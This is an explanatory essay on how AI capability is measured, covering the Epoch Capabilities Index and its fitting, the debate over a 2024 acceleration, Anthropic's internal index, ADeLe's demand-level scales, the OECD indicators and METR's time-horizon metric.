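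Suppose model X scores 60% on an old benchmark, model Y scores 90% on the old one and 20% on a new one, and model Z scores 55% on the new one. X and Z have no test in common, but each shares one with Y. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, working the formula backwards puts Y about 1.8 units above X and Z about 1.6 units above Y, so Z is about 3.4 units above X.

Real data contain many such chains, which never agree exactly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about one-fifth of the 6,802 possible. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks. Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks under consistent conditions. Scores on the other 33 came from outside sources, which often gave different models different software to work with.

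To fit the formula, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

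### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. As with chess ratings, adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Ho and colleagues made both choices using WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense in which a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so one unit of capability equals one logit on WinoGrande and a different number of logits on benchmarks with other slopes.

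The results for some well-known models were:

| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1 (high) | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 2.65 |

"High" refers to a setting that lets the model reason for longer. The formula gives GPT-4 an expected score of 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 93%, so WinoGrande alone would barely separate two models that are far apart on harder tests. Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

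### How well the numbers predict

A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models (R² = 0.81). The predictions are worse when a developer's models have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. One number may not be enough to describe such models, however it is calculated.

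A harder test is to predict something outside the data. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. One extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69), or about 40. A year's growth of 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

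Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined scale did. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The combined scale therefore measures something that carries over to other tests. In this fit, equal steps in capability correspond to equal *ratios* of time horizon, so the fit doesn't show which is the better measure of progress.

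The longer record also lets researchers study questions they couldn't answer with any single benchmark before it saturated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability fell by a factor of about six a year. This estimate is based on only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

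### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 points and a year's growth of 0.55 units is about 13 points. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

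The formula is unchanged, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian way of fitting it, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its exact level. The fitting procedure first sets the zero by making the difficulties sum to 0, and the unit by making the geometric mean of the slopes equal 1. It then converts the results to the public scale.

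Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much slopes differ:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but scores soon reach the top of its scale. WeirdML, which has models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, separates models less sharply but over a much wider range of ability. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, paid for the original paper, and two of its researchers were co-authors. However, Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

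In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the Pakistani news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI estimates that record-setting models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-point lead equals less than a month of progress.

Such small gaps often mean little. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). These intervals overlap, so the case for ranking o3 higher is weaker than it looks from the scores alone.

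The two anchor models are the scale's fixed points, like freezing and boiling water on the Celsius scale. Their scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. But a new set of benchmarks can change the estimated distance between two models, whereas a new thermometer does not change water's freezing and boiling points. If new results widened the gap between the anchors by 10% but left a model at 161 the same distance above GPT-5, that model would fall to 160 without any change in its own benchmark scores.

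### What the curve decides

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The data alone don't support even the claim that the scale is linear, because the equal steps come from the logistic curve.

If three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts the first two 0.85 units of capability apart and the last two 1.35 units apart, a gap 60% larger. The gaps would be equal if scores rose in a straight line with capability. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted held-back scores about equally well, so there was little reason to prefer either.

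The choice of curve matters less for the long-term trend than for individual gaps, because a model near the top of an old benchmark is often near the middle of a newer one, where the curve makes less difference. But we can't settle which scale to use by collecting more data. As with the scales for school grades, we can replace every capability C with exp(C), rewrite the formula to match and get exactly the same predictions. Steady growth of 0.55 units a year then becomes growth by a factor of 1.7 a year. So we can't tell from a straight line on the index, or from an exponential curve of time horizons, whether progress is steady or exponential.

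The method also gives every benchmark the same curve, which it can shift left or right and stretch, but not otherwise change in shape. Real benchmarks vary more. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A benchmark with half very easy and half very hard questions would have a long plateau in the middle, where models of different ability all score about 50%.

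If we gave up the shared shape and assumed only that stronger models score higher, we could still rank models from the results, but we couldn't measure the gaps between them. Assuming a shared curve shape turns the ranking into something like an interval scale, though some benchmarks clearly fit this assumption better than others. It works worst for the newest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are.

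### The speed-up of 2024

The index's most widely discussed result is that progress got faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The best fit put the break between the lines in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI later estimated that growth rose from roughly 8 to 15 points a year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024.

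The method for detecting such changes raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the period covered. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. The change in the real data also fell just short of their threshold of a factor of two.

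Part of the speed-up could come from the benchmarks. People design new tests to separate current models, so newer tests may be sharper, meaning that the same gain in capability produces a bigger jump in scores. The formula should account for this by giving sharper tests a steeper slope, but this works only if the fit estimates the slope correctly. Suppose a model gains 5 points on the index and its score on a test with a slope of 0.21 rises from 50% to 74%. If the fit wrongly gives that test a slope of 0.14, the same rise looks like a gain of 7.5 points.

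New tests can also change which abilities the scale measures. A set of benchmarks with more mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning will favour models trained for those tasks. The scale's "general" capability then shifts towards what the newest models do best.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the result with three other measures. It fits eight kinds of curve to early data and compares how well they predict the results of later models. Progress sped up on the index, time horizons and a separate mathematics index. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest generally gave the best predictions, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with daily values to check that more frequent releases had not created the effect, and the conclusions held.

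The fourth measure used only WeirdML and showed no acceleration. This is consistent with the change in benchmarks having caused the speed-up, because a single benchmark can't shift towards newer tests. Another explanation, offered by Epoch AI, is that developers have not concentrated on training models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. There is also only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably.

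The mathematics index is a weaker check than it appears, because it too moves from older to newer tests around the time of the supposed speed-up. One of its components dates from 2021, but others, including FrontierMath, came out in late 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train on the results. Progress in those subjects probably did accelerate, since developers greatly increased such training at about that time, but the evidence that AI capability as a whole doubled its pace is much weaker.

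### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time with some benchmarks removed at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the zero and unit also made little difference. These checks show that the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but they can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as too much mathematics, because every random subset has the same bias.

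The method also treats each benchmark as one item, whatever its size. Splitting a 1,000-question benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would count its subject twice, even though the models had answered no new questions. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work with individual questions, as PISA does, but developers and testers often publish only the overall score.

Developers may also train for the tests they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results with ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual rate. A gap that large could easily arise by chance, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison would also miss a moderate effect. A developer can also publish a score without having trained for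 the test. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise harder for benchmarks. If so, the index may understate how far behind these models are. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and Epoch AI limits the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Adding older data has a larger effect. When Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023, the growth rate fell to 0.42 units a year. An early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was over one and a half times as large as the step before it. Many users thought the second step was smaller. The researchers suggest this is because so many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that the early estimates rest on little data. Neither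 the scores nor users' impressions are enough to establish which step was really larger.

Any update can also change old values. Epoch AI refits all the data together, so a model's number may shift slightly when someone tests a different model or adds a benchmark. PISA avoids much of this by holding its old questions at their earlier values, and it also publishes a link error. Refitting makes better use of new evidence, but it means that an ECI value needs to be reported with the date of the fit.

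### Anthropic's version

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, which it uses to check whether AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, describes an index fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests or models appear in both the internal and public results, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, and outsiders cannot reproduce them.

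Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. Depending on which of three previous models starts the new trend, progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis, reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year at the low end of this range and from 15.7 to 67.4 at the high end. A late starting point leaves few models on the new line, so a single strong release can largely determine its slope.

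Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of its tests were also too easy for the model. The company accepted that progress had sped up, but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. In interviews, the researchers responsible for the gains said they had made them without much help from AI. Outside reviewers received more detail than the public, who have to take this part of the argument largely on trust.

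By September the trend looked different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, which is expected when few tests are hard enough to show how strong the model is. Claude Opus 5 was at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, too close to rank with confidence. All three were above the old trend line by about the same margin as Mythos Preview. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos Preview raised the line once, and that progress has since continued at its earlier rate.

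## Can tasks be graded on fixed levels of demand?

Epoch AI's index infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, so its values can shift with each update. Another approach is to describe in advance what makes a task hard and grade every task against that description, as a teacher grades essays against a written rubric. Psychometricians call this *criterion-referenced* scoring, in contrast to *norm-referenced* scoring, such as IQ, which compares a person with other people.

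ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) applies the idea to language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint, introduced it (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature* published the revised paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers graded 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, and tested 15 language models on the questions.

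### The 18 scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention | Finding particular details in a mass of information |
| Language | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Learning | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies and generalising from examples |
| Metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know |
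| Social understanding | Working out what others believe, want and intend |
| Reasoning | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning |
| Space | Understanding where objects are and how they interact physically |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, such as medicine and law; everyday life; formal sciences, such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

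Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Its rubric describes the ability and explains each level, with three example questions for each. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for the marble may be level 4 for social understanding but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

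To make level 3 in logic comparable with level 3 in natural science, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to how rare a correct answer would be among people. If a fraction p of people can answer a question, the chance that a random group of n people includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A question's level is the smallest n for which a group of 10ⁿ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. If 1% of people can answer a question, a group of 100 includes such a person only 63% of the time, but a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the question is at level 3. The researchers used this as a rule of thumb when they wrote the rubrics, guided by statistics on how many people reach each stage of education. They did not derive the levels from tests on people, though later work has begun to recalibrate them on human data.

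Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the task. For example, ten easy sums with a single mark for getting all of them right need no more mathematics than one sum, but they are harder because a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised the answer. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. A program calculates it from the number of options, without a rubric, according to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

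### Rating the questions

Grading 16,108 questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings. The human raters in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours for all of them. The researchers instead used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each rating, the model received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

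Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each question independently. They then discussed every question on which their levels differed by two or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. To express agreement, they used an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

Agreement is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones. Agreement among the humans averaged 0.83 before their discussion, with a low of 0.70 for knowledge of social sciences. GPT-4o's agreement with their final levels averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied sciences.

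GPT-4o therefore agreed with the humans about as well as they had agreed with each other. But the index can be high even when raters often differ by a whole level. Random ratings on six levels have a variance of about 2.9, and two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so raters who always differed by one level would score 0.83 (1 − 0.5/2.9). An average of 0.86 is compatible with many such differences. Some differences were larger. The humans gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 0 for applied sciences, presumably because it belongs to natural science, and GPT-4o gave it a 4. The raters also helped write the study, and people who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

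### Reading ability from a curve

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the questions and work out its success rate at each level, counting only questions that are not rated higher on any other scale. This excludes, for example, a level-3 science question that a model might fail because the question also needs level-5 logic. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates and take the level where it crosses 50% as the model's ability.

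Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the 3,785 selected questions correctly. Repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at any level or its ability.

The calculation doesn't use any other model's results, so old values stay the same when new models are added. The choice of questions still matters, because a question is kept even when two scales tie for its highest level. If most level-4 science questions also need level-4 logic, a model that is weak at logic will look weak at science too.

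The 15 profiles differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall level. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, even when they were small. Reasoning models also did better on social understanding, but only about 300 questions tested it.

The researchers illustrate the use of a profile with four abilities:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
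|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success from this ability alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Its surplus in the third ability does not make up for this. A developer who wanted the model to succeed would have to improve the second ability or find a version of the task that demands less of that ability.

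### Predicting success on new questions

The last row of the table comes from the logistic function σ(ability − demand), one of the methods Zhou and colleagues tried for turning profiles into predictions. These chances are hard to combine into one prediction. In this example their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%, so neither average shows the expected failure.

The researchers compared methods by their AUROC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best formula for combining the chances, applied to all 18 scales and unguessability, averaged 0.76.

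A *random forest*, which combines many decision trees, did better. The researchers trained one for each model on that model's past successes and failures, using only the 18 levels and the unguessability of each question. They compared it with two methods that work from the question's text. One used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to predict success. These are the average AUROCs from the preprint, with more weight on models that answered more questions correctly:

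| What the method had to predict | Demand levels | Embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The trained Llama model did as well as the forest on familiar tasks, but the forest was clearly better on new benchmarks. The Llama model also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, while the forest needed four seconds once the questions had their levels. The forest's probabilities were close to actual success rates, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

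Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks. This seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

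Much of the predictive power comes from how hard a question is overall. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On familiar tasks, these ratings gave an AUROC of 0.73, well below the 0.84 from the full set of levels. On new benchmarks the gap was smaller, with 0.70 for the ratings and 0.75 for the full set. Five of the scales plus unguessability reached 0.74 on the new benchmarks. The detailed levels help, but these results do not show that the 18 scales are the right ones. The researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team, accept that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as someone tests which of them predict performance.

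### What benchmarks require

A benchmark that measures an ability well has questions at many levels of that ability, so that it can locate both weak and strong models, and few demands on other abilities. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the levels of the questions. Nine of the 14, including questions from the American SAT and LSAT admission tests, scored 0% for validity. The highest score was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. The percentages fit a simple ratio:

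validity = (scales both claimed and measured) / (scales claimed, measured or both)

SciBench has five scales on its combined list, so an overlap of two gives 40%.

A test can score 0% even if every question uses the claimed ability. For example, a logic test whose questions all needed level-3 logic would be poor at locating a model's ability and could score 0%. The score also depends on how the researchers translated a claim such as "problem-solving skills" into their own scales. Some samples were small, with only 33 questions for one data analysis benchmark and 56 for a reasoning benchmark. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general complaint has independent support. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a team with 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems that undermine the validity of the resulting claims.

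The levels are most useful for explaining why a model gets different results on benchmarks with the same label. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores close to 100% on GSM8K, 62% on the easy half of a set of olympiad problems and 13% on the hard half. Someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K's questions need only low levels of reasoning, while the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3 and the hard ones around level 4. The model's ability is in that range, where a modest increase in demand lowers its score sharply.

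Harder questions do not always need more reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of science questions, is harder mainly because it needs more specialised knowledge. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a widely discussed paper, similarly confuses difficulty with reasoning demand when it takes models' failure on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as evidence against reasoning. Moving a tower of 7 discs takes at least 127 moves and a tower of 10 takes 1,023, but the same rule solves both. On ADeLe's scales, the larger puzzles are harder mainly in volume.

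### Newer models

The strongest model Zhou and colleagues tested, o1, dates from December 2024 and answered 84% of the questions correctly. Today's best models would probably saturate this set of questions, although the scales themselves have no maximum. The best models in the study already had abilities above 5 on some scales, beyond the levels the questions covered. Zhou and colleagues got those values by extending the fitted curve, and they fixed its far end by assuming a success rate of zero at level 20. That assumed point carries half the weight in the fit.

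A proposed second rubric would extend the scales by regrading only the 5+ questions, from 5 to 10+. The rarity rule would be hard to apply in that range, because level 10 corresponds to a group of 10 billion people, more than are alive. The unsolved problems in FrontierMath Erdős would have no level under this rule.

Among newer work, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used the rubrics to study propensities, or what models tend to do rather than what they can do. A language model labeled each prompt's levels of demand. Microsoft also mentions gains in reasoning for GPT-5, but the 15 published profiles stop at o1. The ADeLe Team, which wants the whole field to adopt its system, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint.

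### Ratios between levels

Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as a ratio scale, so a task at level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as one at level 3. Their rarity rule does not support this. Level 3 corresponds to a group of 1,000 people and level 6 to a group of 1,000,000, so the ability needed for the harder task is a thousand times rarer, but the rule does not show that it is twice as great. Earthquake magnitudes are also logarithmic, and a magnitude 6 earthquake is not twice as large as a magnitude 3 earthquake.

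The zero is also chosen. Suppose 0.3% of people can answer one question and 0.0003% can answer another. Groups of about 1,000 and 1,000,000 are needed for a 95% chance of including someone who can, so the questions are at levels 3 and 6. If the researchers had chosen a 50% chance instead, groups of about 231 and 231,000 would be enough, and the levels, allowing decimals, would be 2.36 and 5.36. The difference is still 3, but the ratio has changed from 2 to 2.27, just as ratios of temperatures change between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

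The researchers' curves do not fit another interpretation they offer, that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a curve with a slope of 1, this logarithm falls from 2.3 at level 2 to 0.3 at level 4. If it halved with every doubling, it would never reach zero, so the model's success rate would never fall to the 50% that defines its ability.

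The case for equal steps is better, since each level is meant to be ten times rarer than the one below. But the rubrics define the levels in words, and the researchers have not shown that a question matching the description of level 4 is ten times rarer than one matching level 3. Until someone does, we can be sure only that the levels form an ordinal scale.

The rarity rule also makes the scales partly norm-referenced, because they depend on an imagined human population, though not on which AI models exist. A question about local traditions may be level 1 in one country and level 4 in another, and Zhou and colleagues report that cultural differences caused some disagreements between their raters.

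### Changing the annotator

A commercial model assigns the levels, and its owner can withdraw it. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4o at its least random setting, but irrelevant details still affected the levels. When they shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between the old and new levels averaged 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

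They also tried other models in place of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, which is about as strong, had an average agreement of 0.83 with the human raters, and its levels predicted success on familiar tasks almost as well as GPT-4o's. A much smaller Llama model had an average agreement of 0.74, and its predictions were somewhat worse. So the method does not depend on one company's model, provided the replacement is good enough.

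Good predictions alone don't show that a replacement annotator preserves the scale. Suppose a new annotator rates half of the questions one level higher than GPT-4o did. A random forest trained on the new levels might predict success just as well, but every model's ability would rise by about half a level without any model improving. To detect such a shift, someone has to have both annotators rate the same questions and compare their average levels on each scale, much as WHO's laboratories check each new biological standard against the old one.

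Very hard questions are also difficult to rate because the person or model rating them may not understand what they require. The human raters reported gaps in their knowledge on some of the hardest questions. More capable raters might correct any resulting mistakes, but the corrections would change the levels.

### Percentages and expert ratings

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, reduces a model's abilities to one percentage. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, based on a standard theory of human abilities, and gives each 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The equal weights are a choice, and adding the scores lets one ability make up for the lack of another. A model with half marks in all ten areas and a model with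 full marks in five and none in the rest would both score 50%, but they would fail at different tasks.

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, published in March 2026, uses a different list of abilities. The ADeLe Team considers this framework better grounded than the percentage score but objects that neither provides general scales. The team thinks such scales are needed to explain and predict a model's performance.

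The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine domains: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels with written descriptions, and level 5 represents full human-level ability. Experts consider the evidence about current AI systems and choose the level that fits best. They placed the leading language models of late 2024 at level 3 for language.

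The OECD's indicators cover vision and robots, while the first version of ADeLe covers only text. A minister or a school board can understand a description of level 3 without knowing any statistics. The ADeLe Team accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and useful to policymakers, but prefers to grade tasks and then calculate a model's level from its results on them.

An expert rating is harder to reproduce than a calculation. ADeLe's raters judged single questions with a detailed rubric and still disagreed on some by two levels or more. An OECD expert has to judge a whole domain, in which a system may do some of what level 4 describes and fail at part of level 3. Two careful experts could weigh that evidence differently, and on a five-level scale a one-level difference between their ratings could look like a major advance. The OECD could measure this disagreement by giving the same evidence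 to two panels that do not confer and publishing how often they choose the same level.

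## Can human performance serve as the yardstick?

In the 1780s James Watt was selling steam engines to mill owners and brewers who were used to horses, so he told them how many horses an engine would replace. He reckoned that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds while walking 144 times an hour around a circle with a radius of 12 feet. That is about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, which he rounded to 33,000 and called one *horsepower*. Few horses can keep this up all day, but customers could picture the unit, and engineers still use it, even for engines that don't replace horses.

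Horsepower took only the size of its unit from the horse. Engineers could already calculate work from force and distance, so once Watt had set that size, anyone could test an engine without a horse. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites horsepower as a precedent for measuring AI on a human-based scale. The paper's own scale uses the share of the world's people who could do a task, while a better-known scale uses the time the task takes a skilled person. On both scales, human results determine which tasks count as harder as well as the size of the unit.

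### Timing skilled people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its time horizon in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. Software scores each answer.

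About four people typically attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in minutes, and α and β are two numbers fitted to each model. The formula resembles the item response models used for school tests, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. When p is 50%, the left side is 0, which gives:

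50% time horizon = 2^(α / β)

A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks lasting a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only 13 minutes, so someone who needs reliable results should expect much less from it than the 64-minute horizon suggests.

In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models soon outgrew the tasks. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results on an enlarged set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities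 are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months.

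### Minutes of work and amounts of ability

A model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even though time has a true zero and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, this one release would have added 426 minutes' worth of ability, more than all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. Estimates this high are very uncertain, but the same absurd conclusion follows whenever a model more than doubles its predecessor's horizon.

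Counting doublings of the time horizon gives a more believable comparison. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so Opus 4.5 was about 6.2 doublings ahead of it, and Opus 4.6 added another 1.3. By this count, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

Human working times give a reason to prefer doublings. A practised solver may finish an easy crossword in ten minutes and need five hours for a very hard one, but few people would say that someone who can finish the hard one is thirty times as good at crosswords as someone who can finish only the easy one. Psychologists often model the time a person needs as growing exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals shows steady rather than exponential gains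 in ability.

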